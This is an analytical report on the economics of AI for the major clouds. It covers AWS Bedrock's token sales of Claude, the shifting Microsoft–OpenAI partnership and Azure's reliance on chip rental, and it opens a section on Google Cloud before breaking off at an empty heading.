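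Open weights could also help the clouds bargain with labs, since a hyperscaler could sell DeepSeek or Kimi instead if a lab asked for too much. This gives the clouds leverage only if customers would accept the substitute. On OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, customers still spend mostly on closed models, and Claude leads in most kinds of work.

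## Amazon Web Services: selling Claude by the token

Customers' preference for closed models suits AWS, which sells Claude by the token through Bedrock. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, analysts who work at or with SemiAnalysis, think Bedrock is the main reason AWS's profit margin was rising in early 2026 (*Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, 2026). They estimate that Azure and Google Cloud still earned more than 80% of their AI revenue from renting out chips at that point.

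### How a Bedrock sale works

A company with an AWS account can buy Claude through it. AWS runs the model in its own data centres and adds the charge to the company's AWS bill, but the company is buying from Anthropic, which is the seller of record and sets the terms and the price.

As Ontiveros and colleagues understand the deal, AWS receives a flat fee for the infrastructure, much like rent, and a share of the revenue from Claude. Other terms apply once sales pass certain levels. Anthropic gets access to AWS's customers and can use chips without renting them for years at a time, but it pays more for those chips than it would under a long contract.

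Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion of its services through Amazon's and Google's clouds in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), which draws on Reuters' account of Anthropic's draft prospectus. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in distribution fees, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. This revenue share is an average for the two clouds, so Amazon's own rate could be higher or lower.

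When a customer spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud's share, about $16 at the average rate, as a sales and marketing cost (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require it because Anthropic is the main party to the sale. If AWS records only its own fees, as this arrangement implies, Bedrock's revenue understates how much customers spend through it.

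### A megawatt rented out or sold by the token

Amazon publishes neither Bedrock's revenue nor its margin. The most detailed estimates come from the model that Ontiveros and colleagues published in May 2026, which covers the first quarter of the year:

| Item | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
|---|---|
| Bedrock's revenue, at a yearly rate | $5.5 billion |
| Bedrock's share of AWS's AI revenue | 37%, up from 9% a year earlier |
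| Bedrock customers using Anthropic's models | 80–90% or more |
| Anthropic's yearly revenue per megawatt of Bedrock capacity | about $26 million |
| Bedrock's operating margin | about 55% |

The 37% is consistent with Amazon's total. In a letter to shareholders, Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's AI revenue was running at more than $15 billion a year in the same quarter.

A megawatt measures how much power a data centre can supply to its chips, and so how many chips it can hold. The $26 million is what customers pay for Claude, and AWS keeps only part of it. Whether that part is worth having depends on what AWS would earn by renting out the same megawatt. SemiAnalysis gives no rental price per megawatt in the published part of its analysis, but two other figures allow a rough estimate.

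By early 2026, according to 龙, Anthropic had made long-term commitments of more than $417 billion, covering 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated computing capacity, or about $119 million per megawatt. Spread over ten years, the length of Anthropic's contract with Amazon, that is about $12 million per megawatt a year.

The other figure comes from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who said in October that most server contracts run for five years and usually break even in three, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). If the customer pays the same amount each year, about three-fifths of the rent covers costs. On $12 million of rent, AWS would spend $7.2 million and keep $4.8 million, a margin of 40%. Jassy may have left out the cost of the building, which Amazon starts to pay for two years earlier, so the true margin is probably lower.

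Suppose AWS uses the same megawatt for Bedrock, charges Anthropic $12 million for the infrastructure and takes 16% of the $26 million in sales. The revenue share adds $4.2 million and costs AWS very little. AWS takes in $16.2 million and keeps $9.0 million, a margin of 55%.

The match with SemiAnalysis's 55% is partly luck, because the inputs are rough. But the result does not depend heavily on the rent. If Anthropic's contracts averaged seven years instead of ten, the rent would be $17 million and the Bedrock margin 52%. With either contract length, the revenue share raises a 40% margin above 50%.

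### Who loses when demand is weak

AWS takes more risk in return for the higher margin. Ontiveros and colleagues describe Bedrock sales as riskier for the cloud because they lack the guaranteed rent of a minimum-payment contract. The table assumes that AWS collects the infrastructure fee only on capacity in use. All amounts are in millions of dollars per megawatt per year. Anthropic's columns show what the company has left after paying AWS but before research and other costs.

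| Demand for Claude | Sales | AWS's profit, chips rented out | AWS's profit, Bedrock | Left for Anthropic, chips rented | Left for Anthropic, Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips full, twice the revenue per megawatt | 52 | 4.8 | 13.1 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| Chips full | 26 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| Half the chips in use | 13 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| A quarter of the chips in use | 6.5 | 4.8 | −3.2 | −5.5 | 2.5 |

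When Anthropic rents chips, it takes all the gains and losses. Bedrock moves much of the loss to AWS, but only a little of the gain. AWS receives 16% of the increase if sales double from $26 million, but bears more than 60% of the loss if they fall from $26 million to a quarter of that. On these numbers, AWS earns more from Bedrock than from renting out the chips only if customers use at least 74% of the capacity, and it loses money below about 45%.

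AWS can limit the loss by giving idle chips to another model or customer, which is easy during a shortage. Anthropic also announced in April 2026 that it would use some of the extra capacity from its new Amazon deal for Claude in Bedrock. The deal obliges Anthropic to pay at least $110 billion over ten years, and if that minimum covers the Bedrock capacity, Anthropic takes back some of the risk.

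Test-time compute also affects the two arrangements differently. If Claude's answers become three times as long, a cloud that has rented out its chips earns nothing extra until the lab needs more of them. With Bedrock, AWS earns more immediately because customers pay for the additional tokens. As with DeepSeek's models, this lasts only while there are spare chips. Once all the chips are in use, AWS's income depends on how much revenue Anthropic can get from each megawatt, and longer answers can reduce that amount.

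### Why token sales suit Trainium

A customer who rents Amazon's Trainium chips has to get its software to run on them, and many engineers have years of experience with Nvidia's chips instead, so the customer expects a discount. A Bedrock customer sends and receives text without ever finding out which chip produced it. AWS and the lab adapt the model to Trainium once, which typically takes days according to Ontiveros and colleagues, and every customer can then use it.

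Selling Claude by the token changes who benefits from a cheaper chip. Jassy told investors in July 2025 that Trainium offered 30% to 40% better performance for the price than rival chips, as Fortune (2025) reported. At that rate, work that costs $100 on rival chips would cost $71 to $77 on Trainium. Customers who rent chips can compare the two and demand most of the saving. But Bedrock customers pay the same for a Claude token whichever chip runs the model, so Amazon and Anthropic can split the saving.

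SemiAnalysis also rates Trainium well for tasks limited by memory speed, such as generating answers for many users in one batch. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in November 2025 that Trainium handled more than 50% of Bedrock's tokens. In April 2026, Amazon still said that Bedrock ran most of its inference on the chip, according to Channel Post MEA's *Amazon and Anthropic Deepen their Collaboration*. As on OpenRouter, though, a large share of tokens may bring in a much smaller share of revenue.

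Amazon wants the chip to open a larger market. In the October interview, Jassy compared demand for AI to a barbell, with the labs at one end and companies automating customer service and office work at the other. The ordinary programs that businesses already run are in the middle, and few of them use AI yet. Jassy thinks nearly all of them will in five to seven years, but he says inference is still about ten times too expensive for that.

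If Jassy is right, AWS needs prices to fall, even though it earns a percentage of Claude sales. After a tenfold price cut, AWS would earn the same amount from that percentage only if customers bought ten times as many tokens. The infrastructure fee gives AWS some protection, because serving more tokens takes more chips unless the chips improve as fast as token use grows.

Demand for Trainium also comes from outside Bedrock. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) puts customers' commitments to Trainium at more than $225 billion. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of the chips and OpenAI about two gigawatts, starting in 2027. These labs will use Trainium to train models as well as serve them. Amazon also plans to sell the chip outside AWS from late 2027, which would bring in hardware revenue but let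 other companies serve models on it.

### OpenAI's models arrive

For years, Microsoft was the only big cloud that sold OpenAI's models. AWS added them to Bedrock in spring 2026, after Microsoft's exclusive right ended. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, OpenAI adopted the same kind of arrangement that Anthropic had. By the end of October, Bedrock included GPT-6 Astra and three other general OpenAI models, and AWS was previewing a service, built with OpenAI, for running agents.

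Amazon reported rapid growth in the use of these models but gave no figures, so it is unclear how far they have reduced Bedrock's dependence on Claude. They do give AWS some protection if customers move away from Claude, because those customers can now switch to GPT-6 without leaving AWS or signing up with a new supplier. AWS still collects fees when they switch, but the amount depends on OpenAI's revenue share, which Amazon hasn't disclosed.

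Jassy expects this kind of switching to become normal. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports his forecast that within two to three years, six to eight models will each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads, and most customers will use several of them. Jassy also thinks Bedrock could grow as large as EC2, AWS's core business of renting out computers. Both outcomes would suit Amazon, whose own Nova models are not among the leaders.

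If models do become interchangeable, the company that holds the customer's account gains bargaining power over the labs. But the labs can also gain bargaining power over the clouds by selling through several of them. By May 2026 Microsoft had added Claude and AWS had added OpenAI's models, though no cloud sold Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models together. Clouds that offer the same model at the same price have to compete on something else, such as security, spare capacity or the data a customer already keeps with them.

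### Results for July to September 2026

AWS's sales rose 39.3% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years, according to Amazon (2026). Operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion.

| AWS | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.0 billion | $46.0 billion |
| Operating income | $11.4 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Operating margin | 35% | 39% |

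AWS kept $6.4 billion of the $13 billion in added revenue as operating income, or 49 cents per dollar. This is impressive because a large investment in chips would normally push margins down at first. AWS may have found a more profitable line of business, though cost cuts elsewhere in the division could also explain the result.

Amazon gave two growth rates for Bedrock but no dollar amounts. The number of tokens rose nearly 17-fold in a year, and spending by Fortune 500 companies (the largest American firms by revenue) rose nearly sevenfold. If both rates covered the same customers, they would imply that the average price per token fell by more than half, but the spending rate covers only the largest customers. A shift towards agents, which reread the same context at a steep discount, would also lower the average price even if list prices stayed the same.

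Jassy said on the results call that inference now brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. This may be because thousands of ordinary businesses use models without training any. The figure includes customers who rent chips and run models on them, so it is not the same as Bedrock's share. In July 2025 he had predicted that the largest labs would come to spend mostly on inference. That has not happened at Anthropic, where serving customers fell as a share of computing costs.

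AI is still a small part of AWS. Jassy's October figure of more than $25 billion a year is about 14% of the division's revenue. AWS added about $34 billion to its annualized revenue between the first and third quarters, and roughly $10 billion of that came from AI. Jassy argues that AI also increases sales of other AWS services, because agents use ordinary processors, storage and databases. Amazon has not shown how much of the other $24 billion comes from this, and companies were also moving older systems to the cloud during the same period.

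Amazon's capital spending was $75.9 billion for the quarter, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), which includes a translation of the results call. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion for the year, most of it on AWS, and significantly more in 2027. Over the twelve months to September, the whole company spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, compared with $14.8 billion left over in the previous twelve months.

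Much of this money has yet to appear in AWS's costs, because Amazon spreads the price of a server over its five-year working life. If Amazon had spent all of the quarter's $75.9 billion on such servers, they would add $3.8 billion to its costs every quarter for five years, equal to about a fifth of AWS's current quarterly operating income. The real figure is lower, since some of the money went on warehouses and on buildings that last 30 years. Even so, AWS has to keep growing quickly to hold its margin at 39%.

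Amazon says customers are already waiting. AWS's backlog reached $578 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. AWS was installing more than half a million AI chips a quarter, about one every 14 seconds, and customers took up the capacity almost as fast as it was added. Three months earlier, Jassy had warned that AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027, as Millward reported in *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026). By October, Jassy said AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and much of it for 2028.

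### How secure the margin is

SemiAnalysis, which sells its full model to investors, claims that Bedrock drove the rise in AWS's operating margin. That claim is harder to support than its estimate of Bedrock's size. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, AWS's operating margin rose 2.13 percentage points and customers' spending on Bedrock grew 170%. On SemiAnalysis's figures, that growth would have raised Bedrock's share of AWS's revenue from about 1.4% to 3.7%.

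If 2.3% of a company's revenue earns a 55% margin instead of 35%, its overall margin rises by about half a point. Bedrock's better margin therefore explains roughly a quarter of the increase. Bedrock could explain more if AWS was already paying for idle chips that Claude's customers then used. Nearly all the new revenue would then be profit, raising the overall margin by about 1.5 points, but AWS couldn't repeat that gain once the chips were in full use.

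The analysts expected Bedrock to reach 53% of AWS's AI revenue in the second quarter and to add nine percentage points to AWS's growth. Growth did rise from 28% to 37%, but Amazon doesn't publish how much of the increase came from Bedrock, so it could have had other causes.

AWS's dependence on Anthropic is a more lasting concern. If 80% or more of Bedrock's customers use Claude, a better model from another lab could hurt AWS quickly, unless that lab also sells through Bedrock. Anthropic could also persuade customers to buy from it directly. In the worked example, AWS's profit per megawatt would fall from $9.0 million to $4.8 million if Anthropic rented the same chips and kept all the sales revenue.

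Anthropic shows early signs of a shift to direct sales. Clouds accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48% for the first half of 2026, but El Folio's *Anthropic* (2026) gives 44% for the first nine months, so the share must have dropped below 44% in the third quarter. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, and these figures combine all the clouds, so AWS may have kept its share while other clouds' shares fell.

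Anthropic would still find it hard to stop selling through a cloud that it also depends on for chips, customers and cash. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed it. The two clouds can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and the company warns in its prospectus that this could influence how they allocate capacity and promote its models.

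The end of the shortage would test AWS harder. Jassy says AWS's returns do not depend on scarcity, because customers come for a whole platform, not just chips. But some of Amazon's own evidence suggests they do. On the same call, Jassy reported that short-term capacity on older Trainium chips was selling at higher prices than in the first half of the year. Old chips normally get cheaper, so the rise suggests that buyers will take whatever capacity they can get.

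If supply catches up, AWS's long contracts will protect part of its income, provided the customers can pay. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum alone would be about 19% of the backlog, if Amazon counts all of it there. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, points out that a right to payment does not guarantee Anthropic will have the money when it is due. Bedrock sales are less protected because most of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending at any time.

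AWS may be able to survive lower prices better than its rivals. Jassy claimed that a cloud which gets its capacity from neoclouds has an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one that owns its data centres or leases them long term. Subtracting that from AWS's 39% margin would leave about 4%. Jassy has an interest in making neoclouds look expensive, but a lower margin is plausible because such a cloud also has to pay the neocloud's markup. In a glut, owning its chips would help AWS keep prices low, but it would also leave AWS paying for unused chips.

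## Microsoft Azure: dependence on OpenAI

Azure depends on OpenAI because OpenAI rents Azure's chips, whereas AWS depends on Anthropic mainly because AWS customers buy Claude. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the company's total and more than Xbox or search advertising brought in.

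### From sole supplier to one of several

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to run its services only on Azure. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up this exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer Microsoft each new order for capacity before taking it elsewhere. Microsoft said at the time that it had approved extra capacity mainly for research and training. Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Training was thus the first work to leave Azure, while sales of the models to businesses stayed exclusive to Azure for another 15 months.

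Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025. In return, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft's stake in the restructured company came to about 27%. Azure would keep OpenAI's API until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

Amazon put pressure on this arrangement within months. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and AWS became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In an April memo quoted by index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses. On 27 April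 Microsoft and OpenAI ended the exclusivity.

| Date | Microsoft's hold on compute orders | Microsoft's access to the models | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure was the only supplier | Preferred partner for selling them | Not published |
| January 2025 | First refusal on new capacity | Licence, and the API only on Azure | Paid in both directions |
| October 2025 | $250 billion commitment, no first refusal | Licence to 2032, and the API only on Azure | OpenAI pays until the panel confirms general intelligence |
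| April 2026 | "Primary cloud partner" | Non-exclusive licence to 2032 | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud under the April terms, which Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* give in the same wording. New products still reach Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them. Techzine paraphrased this as "unable or unwilling", which would make it easier for OpenAI to launch elsewhere first. Under the published wording, a chip shortage at Microsoft would not be enough by itself, because Microsoft would also have to choose not to support the product.

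OpenAI's payments stay at 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Neither company has published the cap on them. The companies also did not mention the $250 billion commitment in April, but Microsoft's backlog has grown since then, which suggests that OpenAI has not cancelled it.

### What Microsoft earns when someone buys an OpenAI model

The new terms ended Azure's monopoly but raised its profit on each sale. Suppose a customer spends $100 on an OpenAI model, and the answers use chips that would rent for $40 and cost their owner $24. These figures are invented but give the same 40% rental margin as the AWS example. The table also assumes that the 20% applies to all of OpenAI's sales.

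| Sale | Microsoft's profit now | After the cap or 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Azure sells the tokens | $76 | $76 |
| OpenAI sells them, using Azure's chips | $36 | $16 |
| OpenAI sells them, using another cloud's chips | $20 | $0 |
| AWS sells them through Bedrock | $20 | $0 |

Azure must pay for sales and support out of its $76, but it no longer owes OpenAI a share. When AWS sells Claude, it gets only an infrastructure fee and a percentage. For now, Microsoft also profits when a customer buys GPT-6 from AWS.

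On the published terms, OpenAI receives nothing when Azure sells its models, so it has an incentive to steer customers towards its own service or Bedrock. Microsoft could therefore earn a better margin on a shrinking share of the sales.

### OpenAI's other landlords

OpenAI has signed large contracts with several of Microsoft's competitors:

| Supplier | Reported commitment |
|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion over about five years, reported by The Wall Street Journal in September 2025 |
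| Microsoft | $250 billion, October 2025 |
| AWS | $38 billion in November 2025, plus $100 billion over eight years from February 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion, in three contracts signed during 2025 |
| Google Cloud | Not published; agreed in summer 2025 |

Microsoft has about 35% of the $710 billion for which there are figures. The contracts run for different periods and OpenAI may renegotiate some of them, so the percentage is only a rough guide to future orders.

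Azure's present share of OpenAI's compute spending is probably higher. If $2 billion of the $10 billion that Microsoft received from OpenAI last quarter was revenue share, the other $8 billion was mostly payment for computing. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $12.5 billion in an average quarter. That would put Azure's share at about 64%, or somewhat less if OpenAI's spending was above average by the third quarter. Azure's share is likely to fall as rival data centres open, many of which are still under construction.

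OpenAI wanted capacity faster than Microsoft was willing to build it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a November 2025 interview that he had not wanted Microsoft to become a host for one company. By letting orders go, he limited Microsoft's risk but also reduced its bargaining power, because OpenAI now has other suppliers that have already built capacity for it.

### OpenAI's share of the backlog

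Microsoft's backlog was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. Three months later it was $625 billion. Finance chief Amy Hood told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the new total, or roughly $280 billion, and that the rest had grown 28% in a year.

Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May that OpenAI's part was 2.5 times Azure's annual revenue. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*, that revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, which would put OpenAI's part at $250 billion or more. If OpenAI still owed $250–280 billion at the end of September 2026, it made up 37% to 41% of the $677 billion total.

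AWS depends on Anthropic and OpenAI together about as heavily as Microsoft depends on OpenAI alone. The two labs make up 43% of AWS's backlog if Amazon counts all of Anthropic's $110 billion minimum and OpenAI's $138 billion. However, AWS is less likely to lose both labs at once than Microsoft is to lose OpenAI.

Microsoft's contracts also run out sooner than AWS's, with an average of 2.3 years remaining compared with 6.1, according to Sean. Microsoft's figure includes ordinary software subscriptions, which companies usually renew every one to three years, so OpenAI's contract is probably longer than the average.

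### Why Azure mostly rents out chips

Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that AI brought in 27% of Azure's revenue in early 2026 and that chip rental made up more than 80% of that AI revenue. With Azure's revenue at about $100 billion a year, AI chip rental would bring in roughly $22 billion. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June, including the revenue share, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The periods don't match exactly, but most of Azure's chip rental revenue must come from OpenAI.

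OpenAI already has its own models, its own app and hundreds of millions of users, which are what a cloud's token service would provide. It needs only the hardware, so it rents chips for both training and serving.

That left little for Azure's own token business. Less than a fifth of Azure's AI revenue, about $5 billion a year, came from anything other than renting out chips. SemiAnalysis put revenue from AWS's Bedrock at $5.5 billion, even though AWS appears to count only its fees on Claude, while Azure can count the full price of an OpenAI token. Azure seems to have sold fewer tokens to businesses than AWS, despite years of exclusive access to the best-known models. Ontiveros and colleagues attribute much of AWS's lead to its greater spare capacity, since most of Microsoft's AI chips were already committed to OpenAI.

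Chip rental also earns a lower margin than token sales, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Azure's margin has been falling. The nearest official figure is the gross margin of Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure and online versions of Office. It fell from 71% to 68% in the year to September 2025, while revenue grew from $38.9 billion to $49.1 billion. Gross profit therefore rose by about $5.8 billion on $10.2 billion of extra revenue, or 57 cents per added dollar, which is still a good margin but lower than the margin on Office. Microsoft attributed the decline in its overall gross margin to the growth of its AI infrastructure.

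### The building slowdown and the neoclouds

In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned data-centre projects totalling about two gigawatts. SemiAnalysis describes a pause of about a year, followed by slow progress on a large site in Wisconsin. In its forecast, Microsoft adds about as much capacity as Amazon from 2024 to 2026 but far less in 2027.

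The pause made sense if Microsoft feared building too much for one customer. It turned out badly because demand from other customers also grew. In October 2025 Hood told investors that Azure would be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. By then Microsoft was renting from neoclouds to fill the gap. It signed contracts worth $17.4 billion with Nebius and $9.7 billion with IREN, as well as deals with Nscale and Lambda.

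A cloud can get capacity sooner by renting it than by constructing a new building, but it earns a lower margin on rented capacity. Jassy estimates the gap at about 35 percentage points. If Azure earned a 40% margin on chips in its own buildings, it would earn about 5% on chips rented from a neocloud, and renting a quarter of its capacity would lower its average margin to about 31%.

Microsoft also depends on its suppliers' schedules. Some outside capacity arrived late in the quarter to September 2026. This may partly explain why Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment after forecasting more than $50 billion, a gap noted in Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026).

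### Who gets the scarce chips

Microsoft has to divide the chips that OpenAI doesn't rent between its own needs and Azure's other customers. Hood said on the January 2026 results call that Microsoft first covers the growth of its Copilot assistants for Office and for GitHub, its service for programmers. It then supplies research and product development, and Azure's other customers get the remainder.

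Azure grew 39% in the quarter Hood was discussing. She said growth would have been above 40% if all the AI chips that came online in the previous six months had gone to Azure. Each percentage point was worth about $200 million that quarter, so her statement implies at least a few hundred million dollars in lost revenue. This estimate leaves out later revenue from customers who went to another cloud and stayed there.

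Putting Copilot first makes sense as long as its answers are short. Suppose a subscriber pays $30 and asks 300 questions a month, and tokens cost Microsoft $2 per million (all invented figures). The subscriber then costs Microsoft 30 cents a month if answers average 500 tokens, but $12, or 40% of the subscription, if they average 20,000. Microsoft would charge an Azure customer for the extra tokens, but it earns nothing more from a flat subscription.

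Microsoft has responded by charging for use. Nadella told investors in October that Copilot was adding usage charges to its subscriptions, and that GitHub customers had more than doubled their use of agent credits since usage billing began. *微软财报会实录* (黄, 2026) reports that around 90% of Copilot queries now go through an automatic mode that picks a model by quality, speed and cost. This lets Microsoft reserve expensive reasoning for questions that need it.

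The allocation is also more flexible than a fixed ranking. Nadella described a single pool of hardware that Microsoft moves between Azure, Copilot and Foundry, its catalogue of AI models, depending on where it is most valuable. Software can also get more work out of the same hardware. Copilot's throughput, for example, rose more than 50% in one quarter. According to 장 (2026), in *AI에 클라우드 판 '흔들'*, Hood told investors in October that some AI capacity had arrived late, but that Azure had beaten expectations by running its AI chips more efficiently and selling ordinary processors that had been underused.

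### Claude, Microsoft's own models and Maia

Microsoft began to reduce its reliance on OpenAI's models before the exclusivity ended. In September 2025 it added Claude to its Office assistant, although the model ran outside Microsoft's data centres at first. In November it brought Claude to Foundry in a deal that also committed Anthropic to buying computing capacity from Azure. Customers who prefer Claude for programming no longer need to open an AWS account to use it.

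By October 2026, Foundry had more than 120,000 customers, and its revenue had more than tripled in a year. The number of customers building agents with several models had grown fivefold, and revenue from open-weight models had grown tenfold. Microsoft gave no dollar amounts, so the open-weight business could still be tiny. Nadella credited OpenAI's latest models for part of Foundry's growth, so they are evidently still important despite diversification.

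Microsoft also trains its own models, under the name MAI. It says it aims to match the leading models three to six months after their release, at a far lower training cost. Nadella said the latest base model, MAI Base 2, took 4 to 12 times less computing to train than comparable open-weight models Microsoft had tested. Three million people used the MAI programming model in GitHub Copilot in one month. For routine work, a model six months behind the leaders may be good enough, and Microsoft pays no licence fee to use its own.

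Maia, Microsoft's custom chip, is less established than Amazon's Trainium. Microsoft introduced the current version, Maia 200, in January 2026 as a chip for serving models. Nadella said it had improved tokens per watt by up to 1.7 times in Teams and Copilot. He expects the next version, Maia 300, to produce 40% more tokens per watt than leading systems built on graphics processors. If it does, a data centre with a fixed power supply could serve 40% more tokens, though the savings also depend on the chip's price.

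Teams and Copilot are natural places for Microsoft to start using its Maia chip because it controls their software. Azure's reliance on chip rental holds Maia back, because customers who rent chips, unlike those who use Amazon's Bedrock, have to adapt their own software to the chip. Growth in Foundry would let Microsoft run more work on Maia without customers having to deal with the chip.

### Results for July to September 2026

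Microsoft as a whole is growing more slowly than its cloud, but it remains very profitable. These are the main figures from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, with Azure's revenue from Bishop:

| Item | July–September 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue | $92.3 billion | +19% |
| Operating income | $45.9 billion | +21% |
| Microsoft Cloud revenue | $63.9 billion | +30% |
| Azure revenue | $33.2 billion | +48% |
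| Backlog | $677 billion | +73% |

This was the first time Microsoft had published Azure's quarterly revenue. Azure grew 48%, faster than AWS's 39% but slower than the 55% Synergy estimated for the whole cloud market.

OpenAI accounts for a good deal of the growth. Azure's revenue rose by $10.8 billion from about $22.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI paid Microsoft an average of $6 billion a quarter in the year to June 2026. Assuming Microsoft counts all this money under Azure, the rest of Azure grew 41% if OpenAI was already paying $6 billion a quarter in September 2025, or 26% if it was paying only $4 billion. Microsoft has not published the figure needed to determine the actual rate.

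Microsoft's net income rose 32% in the quarter to September 2026, partly because of its stake in OpenAI. The stake added $0.2 billion to profit, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. Excluding the stake's effect, net income grew 18%.

### Committed tenant or single customer

Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, presents the relationship as a danger. In April, Microsoft (2026) reported AI revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123%. If growth was steady, its AI revenue over the full year was about $31–34 billion, and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI was 70% to 78% of that. Dividing by the $37 billion rate instead gives 65%, but this compares a full year's total with a rate from near the end of a fast-growing year. The true share is lower if Microsoft leaves OpenAI's revenue-share payments out of its AI total.

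OpenAI can't simply leave, which reduces the risk to Microsoft. It has promised Microsoft $250 billion, more than six years of spending at the current $10 billion a quarter. The more OpenAI pays in the early years of that commitment, the sooner Microsoft recovers the cost of the chips. OpenAI has shown no sign so far of falling behind on its bills. It owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, but that is only about 66 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI.

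Microsoft will collect what OpenAI has promised only if OpenAI can pay, however, and OpenAI has also promised hundreds of billions of dollars to other suppliers. If it stopped paying altogether, Microsoft would lose the assumed $2 billion of revenue share and $8 billion of rent each quarter. During a shortage, Microsoft could soon find other customers for the chips. In a glut, it might get half the rent, leaving it $6 billion a quarter worse off, or about 13% of its operating income. Azure would look much weaker, but Microsoft would still have about $40 billion a quarter in operating income, whereas a neocloud that lost its main customer might not survive.

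Dependence on OpenAI is more of a threat to Azure's growth than to Microsoft's finances. The more likely danger is that OpenAI honours its commitment but then buys further capacity from Oracle or AWS, or uses its own data centres. Microsoft could do little to stop this, because it has already given up exclusivity and its right of first refusal.

If OpenAI moved its own computing elsewhere, Microsoft could still sell OpenAI's models on Azure and keep the revenue, under a licence that lasts until 2032. Amazon would not have such a right to Anthropic's models if Anthropic left. OpenAI's revenue-share payments end in 2030, or whenever they reach the cap.

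## Google Cloud: one company with chips, models and a cloud

Google has a leading model of its own, while AWS depends on Anthropic's models and Azure on OpenAI's. Google DeepMind develops Gemini, Google's engineers design the TPU chip, and Google Cloud sells both. Google Search and the Gemini app need the same chips, so Google Cloud's customers compete with the rest of the company for capacity.

### Four ways to earn from serving

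Google sells Gemini by the token. By the third quarter of 2026, its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for customers' software, according to the translated results call in 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). A year earlier, Google (2025) put the figure at 7 billion. The latest rate amounts to about 320 trillion tokens a week, 1.5 times what OpenRouter handled in a week of November.

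Google also sells Claude under an arrangement like the one Anthropic has with AWS. Google collects a fee for the computing and a share of the revenue.

Google Cloud's third source of income, and by far the largest in early 2026, is renting out chips, both TPUs and Nvidia's. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, says it has more than 100 "significant" TPU customers (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*).

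Google Cloud's newest business is selling TPU systems outright. A system includes the chips, networking and software, and the buyer installs it in its own data centre. Anthropic is one buyer. Google is also making the systems available through Oracle and Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

Selling a customer one Google product can lead to sales of others. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta first rented ordinary graphics processors from Google, then adopted Gemini on a large scale, and later agreed to a very large purchase of TPU hardware. But once a customer owns the hardware, Google earns nothing from the tokens it produces. TPU sales can therefore raise Google's revenue while reducing the hyperscalers' share of serving.

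### What owning the chip and the model adds

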